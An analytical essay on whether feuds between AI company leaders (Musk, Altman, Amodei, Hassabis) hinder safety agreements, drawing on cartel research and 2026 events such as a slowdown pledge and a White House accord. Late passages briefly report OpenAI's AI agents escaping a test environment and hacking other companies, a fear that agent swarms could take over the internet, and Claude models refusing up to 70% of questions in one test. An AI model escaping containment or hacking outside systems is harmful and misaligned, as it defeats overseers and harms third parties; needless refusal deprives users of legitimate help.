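Members of a cartel agree to compete less but can cheat in secret, a problem that safety agreements also face. Cartels are often illegal, so their members usually can't ask a court to enforce the deal.

In 1927 American cane sugar refiners had too much capacity and were undercutting each other with secret discounts. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) describes how 14 of the 15 refiners formed a trade association to stop the secret discounts. The Sugar Institute required members to announce their prices publicly and charge every customer the same, but it did not fix prices or set quotas. Much of the evidence about how it worked comes from notes that Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote for about six colleagues, so the notes are probably quite candid.

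Members were wary of giving each other information. An early proposal would have made them submit any report the institute demanded, but the refiner Arbuckle Brothers refused. Under the final rules, a reporting plan bound only the members that had approved it. The largest firms were the least willing to share. Members exchanged production and delivery figures without much difficulty but shared sales figures for only a short time. The institute also had little power to punish anyone, since expelling a member for misconduct required the votes of at least two thirds of the directors present.

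To protect confidentiality, the institute's staff gave out only the totals of members' figures. A refiner could still use these to look for cheating. Suppose it normally delivered 60 tons a month out of an industry total of 1,000. If it delivered only 50 one month while the total stayed the same, it had lost 10 tons of business to competitors, perhaps because one of them was offering secret discounts. It could then investigate, but it couldn't tell from the total which competitor to suspect.

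Members could have lied in their reports, which the institute never audited. But Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone lied, except in reports on undelivered orders. This may be because false figures might not have matched what brokers and customers knew, or the records of raw sugar purchases. If so, these independent sources of information partly made up for weak formal checks.

Within a year the institute had doubled the share of the sugar price that exceeded the cost of producing one more unit. Some members cheated. Later work by Genesove and Mullin, cited in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), found that other members mostly ignored violations or matched them rather than starting an all-out price war. The institute also gave accused firms a chance to prove their innocence. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against its main activities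 and the members dissolved it.

### What ends a cartel

Levenstein and Suslow's survey of earlier research found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse in less than a year, but others last for decades. In four samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement among members contributed to between 24% and 59% of breakdowns. In a separate set of 19 industry case studies, the most common cause was new competitors entering the market, which ended just over a third of the cartels. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating alone ended less than a tenth.

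Researchers did not count personal hostility as a separate cause. If a chief executive walked out because they couldn't stand another member, the case would probably be counted under disagreement or bargaining. Hostility could therefore explain at most 24% to 59% of the breakdowns in the four samples, unless it also contributed to some of the external causes. The true share is probably much lower, because firms have ordinary financial reasons to cheat or demand a larger share. The figures leave out cartels that never formed because the parties disliked each other too much to start.

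Successful cartels put more effort into monitoring than into punishment. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, companies exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy the excess amount the next year from a company that had fallen short. This reduced the benefit of overselling and compensated the company that had lost sales. Senior executives known as "the masters" agreed broad policy, and lower-level staff called "the sherpas" ran the cartel day to day, so routine cooperation did not depend entirely on how well the heads of the companies got on.

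Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, looked at 81 international cartels convicted in the US or Europe since 1990. About a third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from the cartel's plan, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be partly a symptom, since a failing cartel has more cheating to punish. But it can also be a mistake, because a firm whose sales fall can't always tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less.

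Members close to bankruptcy also made collapse more likely, as one would expect of firms that can't wait for future profits. A struggling AI company might therefore be a less reliable partner than a prosperous one with a more hostile chief executive.

Rivals seem to get better at cooperating with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894. In 1906 they formed a better one, which lasted fifty years. Levenstein and Suslow report that the historian of these cartels attributes the second one's success to the brewers' earlier failures and a stronger trade association. Rivals whose first agreement fails may therefore still be able to make one that lasts.

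### Friends in the hotel business

In *Friendships among competitors in the Sydney hotel industry*, Ingram and Roberts (2000) found that hotels earned more revenue per available room when their managers were friends with managers of competing hotels. The benefits were greatest when many of those competitors were also friends with each other. Revenue per available room is a hotel's room revenue divided by its total number of rooms, including empty ones.

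Friends may earn more because they collaborate, compete less fiercely and give each other better information. In a close-knit group, a manager can also check one friend's story with another, and the group can pressure anyone who behaves badly. Friendship thus provides some of the monitoring and sanctions that the sugar refiners tried to get from a trade association.

Some of the extra revenue may come at the expense of guests, who find it harder to play one hotel off against another. Managers of successful hotels may also find it easier to make friends, in which case the friendships explain less of their success than they appear to.

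Social ties affected cartels too. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study of British shipping by Podolny and Scott Morton, which found that a cartel was more likely to accept a new competitor peacefully if the newcomer's owner had high social status, and more likely to start a price war if the owner had low status. The established firms wanted profits in both cases, but they seem to have found high-status owners easier to cooperate with.

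Westphal and Zhu cite evidence that friendships between the chief executives of rival firms can help the firms to collude, but have become increasingly rare. They argue that firms compensate by appointing friends of a competitor's chief executive to their own boards. Such a director might be able to mediate between two hostile chief executives, as Patrinos did between Collins and Venter.

### How much depends on personal relations?

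Hostility is a poor guide to the outcome in these cases. The chemical firms were not known for feuding, yet their programme achieved little, while the sugar refiners distrusted each other and kept their agreement going for eight years. Nobody has measured hostility, monitoring and penalties across the same set of agreements, so how much each affects the outcome is unknown. Personal relations probably matter most when rivals are deciding whether to talk at all, or whether to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

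The cartel record does not show that agreements can survive extreme hostility. Cartel members want more money, and most presumably don't mind if the others make more too. A leader with σ = 0.8 would value equal extra profits for two firms at only a fifth of what a selfish leader would, and might not think them worth the legal risk. The most spiteful leaders may therefore be missing from the record because they never joined a cartel.

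Researchers also see an unrepresentative sample of the agreements that formed. Levenstein and Suslow warn that successful cartels are more likely to leave records and attract study, and that many samples include only cartels that prosecutors caught. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, but even a sample that large can't show how undetected cartels differ. Among scientists, the bias may favour failures to cooperate, since a feud like the one between Collins and Venter attracts more attention than rivals who quietly share their data.

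Studies of failed cartels are less common. One is Paul MacAvoy's work on nineteenth-century American railroads, which Levenstein and Suslow also discuss. MacAvoy argued that the railroads' cartels failed because they had no way to stop members from cheating.

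## How hostile are the heads of the leading AI companies, and what has it affected?

Journalists and courts have documented two feuds among the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have fought for years in court and on social media. Altman is also on bad terms with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used to work for him. Personal hostility may have helped split OpenAI in 2020, but most of the decisions that people blame on these feuds also made commercial sense. The clearest signs of dislike, insults and a photograph, had little to do with safety.

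We can sort the main episodes by asking what a selfish firm with no ill will would have done. A leader may also oppose a rival on principle, because they think it is reckless, without any personal dislike.

| Episode | Selfish reason | Principled reason | Is animus needed to explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Weak, as it was a nonprofit | Fear of Google controlling AI | No |
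| Musk leaves OpenAI, 2018 | He couldn't get control | Objections to its conduct | No |
| Amodei and colleagues leave, 2020 | A company of their own | Concern about safety | Can't tell |
| OpenAI rushes out ChatGPT, 2022 | Launching first | None | No |
| Musk sues OpenAI, 2024 | Slowing a competitor | Defending a charity | Can't tell |
| Anthropic's advertisements, February 2026 | Winning customers | Dislike of adverts in chatbots | No |
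| New Delhi photograph, February 2026 | None | None | Yes, unless it was confusion |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, early 2026 | Winning a contract | Belief that governments should decide | No |
| Amodei's memo about that deal | Keeping staff loyal | Anger about safety | Can't tell |
| Race to list shares, June 2026 | Influencing investors | None | No |
| Musk–Altman insults, July 2026 | Influencing investors | Warning the public | Probably, given their tone |

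### Google, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Musk, Altman and several others launched OpenAI in 2015 to counter Google's dominance in AI (Fortune, 2023). According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Musk was obsessed with the idea that Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, would dominate the world's most powerful technology. Axios describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. If that is right, Musk's mistaken view of Hassabis's intentions helped start the race.

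OpenAI's founders probably wanted more than money, since they started a nonprofit rather than a company. Their choice can also be explained without personal dislike. Altman later testified that they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

By 2018 Musk reportedly thought OpenAI was falling behind. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how he offered to take control of it and considered folding it into his car company, Tesla. When the other founders refused, he left the board and stopped funding OpenAI. He had provided $38 million of the roughly $1 billion he promised.

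OpenAI says Musk gave the company no chance of success and planned to build AGI at Tesla instead. Musk says he stopped funding OpenAI because of deceptive conduct. A backer acting only in his own interest would also have stopped funding a project that he couldn't control and expected to fail.

Altman took his falling-out with Musk personally. At the 2026 trial, he said that he had thought very highly of Musk, and that Musk had "abandoned us" and kept attacking the company in public. In 2023 he had blamed the falling-out on "disagreement, mistrust, egos" and compared it to fights within religious sects, where people with nearly the same beliefs quarrel most bitterly. Research on rivalry also suggests that it is strongest between similar people with a shared history.

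### Musk's lawsuits

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, a year after launching xAI as a competitor. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose for profit. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI called the suit sour grapes from a man who had failed to get control of the company, and said he wanted to undercut its growth to help xAI.

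Musk asked for Altman's removal from the board and $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity. Giving the money away makes greed a less likely motive, but a win would still have badly weakened OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's company xAI. If a lawsuit costs $50 million and has a 5% chance of causing OpenAI a setback worth $2 billion to xAI, the expected benefit is $100 million, so a selfish owner of xAI would sue.

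If the setback were worth only $500 million to xAI, xAI would lose $25 million on average by suing. But if the setback also cost OpenAI $10 billion, suing would harm OpenAI by $500 million on average, so an owner with a spite weight (σ) above 0.05 would still sue. Because a lawsuit is such a cheap way to hurt a rival, even one filed out of spite might be evidence of very little spite.

After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

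The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Musk's complaint about OpenAI, or OpenAI's about him, was justified. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

The best evidence of hostility is a text message that Musk allegedly sent to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, two days before the trial. Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that Musk asked about a settlement and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The Next Web reports that Brockman suggested only that Musk drop his claims against the individual defendants, which would have been a much less generous offer. The jury never saw the message because the judge ruled that settlement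 talks were inadmissible.

A threat to ruin someone's reputation sounds hostile, but a selfish negotiator might also make one to get a better offer. Musk had started the conversation by asking about a settlement.

xAI separately accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026, finding no plausible claim that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. xAI appealed in July. This case doesn't need animus to explain it, since Apple sued OpenAI on similar grounds the same month.

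Musk's dispute over Apple's App Store comes closer to a test of personal rivalry, because he had parallel cases against two opponents, Apple and OpenAI. In September 2026 he tried to drop the case against Apple but not the one against OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). A grudge against Altman might explain this, but Musk also had a business reason to make peace with Apple alone, because his companies need Apple to distribute their apps.

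### Why Amodei left OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. He said in 2023 that the group's members trusted each other and believed AI models would keep improving with more computing power and needed strong safeguards.

A Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished, adds quarrels over power and credit. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Some of the quarrels they describe were about principle:

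- In 2017, Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel.
- Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning.

Other quarrels were more personal. In 2018, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised not to put Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei kept Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's language models, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, he told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman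 and Sutskever, and that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate other people's projects.

A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, which they denied. He said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in that executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. In a peer review that Altman called "tough but fair", Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her own way.

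Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. He also wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that work for the public good, and argued for a mixture of 25% the first and 75% the second.

Amodei had serious objections to how OpenAI worked, disliked some of its leaders, and had a great deal to gain. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Any of these three explanations could be enough. Even the demand to report to the board could reflect ambition, distrust of Altman or a wish to protect safety research.

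If better relations would have kept Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, their departure is probably the largest effect that personal hostility has had on the AI race, because it created another leading developer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an extra team makes a race more dangerous. But the model assumes that every team cares equally about safety, and Anthropic's founders would say that they care more.

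In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and briefly discussed merging the company with Anthropic under Amodei. Amodei reportedly declined both the merger and Altman's job (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*). A leader who cared only about beating Altman would surely have been tempted to accept. The proposal still infuriated many OpenAI employees, who stayed angry after Altman returned a few days later.

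### Products and share listings

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. OpenAI was considering a March 2023 release for a chat assistant. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to produce one as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

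ChatGPT's launch is the clearest case of the rivalry speeding up a release, by about four months. But a selfish firm would also want to launch first, and ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. Altman might also have launched early if the rumours had been about a company run by strangers.

The two companies raced again in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially with US regulators on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. The first to list could influence how investors value both companies and present its chief executive as the leading voice of AI, so status may have played a part. According to Daily Sabah's version of the Reuters story, Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon. He reportedly told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. Altman said publicly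 that he didn't want to rush.

Competition has also affected safety policies. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reports that Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back any new model it did not yet know how to make safe, even if no other developer held back. A developer that expects its rivals to keep going has little selfish reason to stop alone, so self-interest can explain the change without animus.

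### Advertisements and a photograph

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. Each of the four adverts opened with a word such as "betrayal" or "deception" and showed a chatbot interrupting its advice to sell something. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would never run adverts that way. He added that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay.

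Attacking a larger competitor's weak point is ordinary marketing. The Journal reports that Anthropic's strategy, in its staff's words, was to present the company as the "healthy alternative". The marketing writer Mark Ritson called the campaign the first effective brand strategy in AI.

Altman's reply is a little harder to explain as a business decision. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, said a market leader shouldn't mention the competition. Altman may have been annoyed, or he may have thought he would lose customers if he didn't answer the accusation. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* (2026) links the sniping to the rising cost of staying competitive and the pressure to produce returns.

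Less than two weeks after the Super Bowl, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked AI leaders at a summit in New Delhi to join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei stood next to each other but did not hold hands, while other leaders on the stage, including Google's Sundar Pichai, did. Altman told reporters he had been confused about what to do when Modi grabbed his hand.

A selfish firm would have had no reason to refuse, since it loses nothing by holding hands and looks petty if it refuses. If the refusal was deliberate, it is the purest example of hostility in this history, though also the least important.

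### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted limits on uses such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department during the dispute.

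Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's statements were "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that many of Altman's comments were "straight up lies". He also accused Altman of using the dispute to help OpenAI. Altman thinks governments should be more powerful than AI companies. In an interview quoted in Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*, he argued that the industry can't announce that it has built the most powerful technology ever and then refuse to give it to the government.

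OpenAI's deal can be explained without animus. The contract was valuable, and companies that want to keep the government's goodwill have an obvious reason to accept its terms. Google, whose leaders had no comparable history with Amodei, agreed a couple of months later to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

Better relations might still have changed the outcome. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish one of them. A joint refusal requires each company to trust that the others won't take the contract, and Amodei and Altman were unlikely to trust each other that much. Even if they had, Google and xAI would also have needed to refuse.

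Amodei's memo is more ambiguous. He had just lost business to a competitor over a principle, which would make most people angry. He was also writing to his own employees, who might be more loyal if they despised the competitor. But he went beyond the contract to judge Altman himself, calling his conduct part of "a pattern of behavior" that Amodei had often seen.

According to the Journal, Amodei had also sent colleagues messages comparing the court case between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He had little commercial reason to say such things in private, so the messages are better evidence of real dislike than the adverts, but they don't show what he would give up to hurt Altman.

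### The insults of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing secrets to help OpenAI's hardware business. OpenAI denied the accusation. Musk responded on his social network, X, with "Scam Altman strikes again" and several similar posts. Altman replied that Musk was the one selling investors on data centres in space that wouldn't be ready soon. Musk said the data centres would start flying the following year, and that Altman could see them if his "parole officer" approved.

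Personal hostility seems to be the best explanation for the number and tone of the posts. The two men's companies had just launched competing AI models one day apart, and both men wanted investors' money, so a selfish executive might have raised doubts about a rival's honesty or business plan. But a joke about a parole officer is unlikely to persuade many investors, and one post about Apple's lawsuit would have made the point.

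None of this visibly affected either company's safety precautions. It could still matter indirectly if each man now expects the other to use any private discussion against him.

### Principled distrust can look like enmity

*The AGI Chronicles*, a 2026 book by the journalist Kevin Roose, examines what drives Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. According to VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, Roose thinks Amodei believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must finish before reckless people do. VandeHei finds it unclear whether those people are in China or at OpenAI.

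A leader like this could act like a hostile one without feeling any spite. Suppose Amodei cares only about whether AI turns out well, and thinks there is an 80% chance of this if Anthropic wins and a 40% chance if OpenAI does. He would then value OpenAI's success half as much as Anthropic's, which is an enmity (*e*) of 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If outside testing convinced him that the chance of a good outcome under OpenAI was 72%, his enmity would fall to 0.1. The same evidence would not reduce enmity caused by resentment of Altman's wealth or fame.

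Altman's reputation makes this kind of distrust hard to remove. VandeHei writes that countless former colleagues accuse him of telling different people different things, and that Amodei and Musk loathe him for it. The 2018 promises are an example, if the Journal's sources are right. Altman says his statements on AI companies working together for safety have been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade". Someone who thinks a rival breaks promises has a selfish reason to reject an agreement that nobody can check, even if they don't dislike the rival.

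VandeHei describes Hassabis as a scientist in a race he didn't want, who is now trying to recapture his "magic and glory". That sounds like concern for status rather than hostility towards Altman or Amodei. That concern could make him willing to join an agreement that gave scientists more control, especially if he got some of the credit.

These are a journalist's summary of another journalist's reading of three people, so they shouldn't carry much weight.

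### What the companies did together

The same companies have cooperated on safety throughout much of this history. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and shared practices on the safety of advanced AI. Musk's xAI was not a founder, but it was only about two weeks old at the time. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their systems and worrying new capabilities.

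In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each company used its own tests, and both relaxed some safeguards so that the other could look more closely. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Goldman says the companies have tested each other's models before release, but the models in this exercise were already public, so the tests couldn't delay a product.

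Taking part in the tests is some evidence against extreme spite. If both companies gained equally, taking part shows only that each leader's σ was below 1, or each company's σ if others made the decision. If OpenAI gained twice as much as Anthropic, Anthropic's σ was below 0.5. The true values may be above these limits, because the tests also gave each company a chance to publish its rival's faults.

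A commercial dispute in the same months didn't stop the testing. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in August 2025, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The testing took place before the advertisements and the Pentagon dispute, so it doesn't show that the two companies would do the same now.

Shared technical standards are weaker evidence of goodwill because they are usually profitable. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it a few months later, and in December 2025 the two companies helped set up a neutral foundation to oversee it. OpenAI could have promoted a competing standard, and a leader unwilling to give Anthropic credit might have done so even if the result was somewhat worse for customers.

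Business can also overcome hostility. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting Musk's data centre to cope with its rapid growth. Musk could earn money from Anthropic while helping it compete against OpenAI, which he disliked more, so the deal is weak evidence of whether he would cooperate with Altman.

### The staff petition

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

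Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. Neither blamed the chief executives' feuds in their statements. Employees should know something about what drives their companies, but few would accuse their boss of a vendetta in a public petition.

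The petition shows that not all employees share their leaders' hostility. Many of the signatories could probably work with their counterparts on testing or monitoring even if their bosses weren't speaking to each other. But employees can't commit their companies to slowing down, and the 1,200 who chose to sign may not be typical of the workforce.

OpenAI also helped to shape the petition's wording, and Altman said that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development on 4 June, so Altman was supporting an idea that his rival had publicly backed first. A leader who mainly wanted to deny Amodei credit would have found that difficult. But Altman had his own reasons by then. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said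 OpenAI had paused training its models because of the incident.

In October 2026, a month after both men had endorsed a slowdown, Altman told *Vanity Fair* that Musk was a "bully" whom one sometimes has to punch back, but that he would "of course" work with him (Welch, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully' Who Only Respects People* (2026) adds that Altman thinks Musk respects only people who fight back. Taken at face value, this is closer to tit-for-tat than to spite, because Altman presents retaliation as a way of dealing with Musk and not as an end in itself. But Altman gave up nothing by saying he would work with Musk, and the statement would be more convincing if he had offered Musk something that OpenAI would rather keep.

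## What happened after the rivals endorsed a slowdown in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four AI companies, some of whom had sued or insulted each other, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether feuding leaders can agree on safety. Their feuds did not stop them from endorsing the same plan, but by early December they had no binding limit on speed. Money, law and politics explain this at least as well as hostility does.

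### Nine hours on a Saturday

The endorsements came at the end of a bad week for the industry. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems under human control, replied that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

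On Friday, *Fortune* asked Sam Altman why he didn't get in a room with Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis and make a plan. Altman replied, "I think that will happen", and mentioned private discussions that he wouldn't announce in advance. He also said the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

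The next day's statements, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records them, were:

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | Statement | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei (Anthropic) | An essay arguing that companies must slow down | Outside evaluators inside the company |
| 11 a.m. | Musk (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman (OpenAI) | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | None in the post |
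| 7 p.m. | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The direction is right, but "the details need working through" | None |

Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman's was less surprising, because he had told OpenAI's staff earlier in the week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he had made the remark about egos before Amodei's essay appeared. The four statements were therefore probably not independent reactions to the essay, and some of the leaders may already have been talking to each other.

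### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

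He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
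3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. Amodei also defined "pacing" loosely. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but they would not have to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

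A few days later, Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). So two companies had accepted the first step, but nobody had promised to go slower than they otherwise would have.

### How much an endorsement reveals

A developer gives up little by endorsing a slowdown, and might do so without meaning to slow down. In the stag hunt used earlier to show the effect of spite, a developer that has decided to be hasty gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is hasty. It would like its rival to slow down whatever its own plans are, so it has a reason to praise caution.

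The endorsements are some evidence about hostility, though. Altman and Musk named Amodei and gave him credit, which someone who resented him would dislike doing. Suppose the endorsement was worth 2 to OpenAI in public goodwill and 3 to Anthropic. Altman would then endorse the plan only if his spite weight (σ) was below two thirds. This limit is loose, and it would be looser if silence would have been very damaging. With midterm elections 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

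Amodei also made it easy for his rivals to agree. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His slogan came from the staff petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed, so Altman did not have to adopt Anthropic's phrase.

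### From a joint plan to a White House accord

By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced an antitrust lawsuit. The plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

Eight days later, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main terms:

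- Each company has "robust internal controls".
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board evaluates the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

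None of these steps limits how fast a company can improve its models. A company whose controls worked could pass every audit while accelerating. The accord therefore resembles Amodei's first step but leaves out his second. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Basu also reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

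The terms also look weaker than the nuclear industry's arrangements after Three Mile Island, under which a regulator could order a shutdown. They are closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which firms assessed themselves, though the AI companies promised to bring in outside assessors.

Anthropic went further than the accord in one respect. In October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR would publish its own results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents.

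### Did anyone slow down?

The clearest delay Altman announced in September was to OpenAI's initial public offering. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it while private. He also told *Fortune* that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on safety, but this was a judgement about what would be wise, and he set no date or limit.

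On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people had held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

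- On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, then without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. This supports Amodei's claim that AI was helping to build its successors.

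Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted the finding with Anthropic's public position, but the finding is poor evidence that the company broke its word. The comparison covers the period since October 2025, nearly all of which came before the essay, and METR's visit ended less than seven weeks after it appeared. Amodei had also said that serious pacing would need the whole industry to take part.

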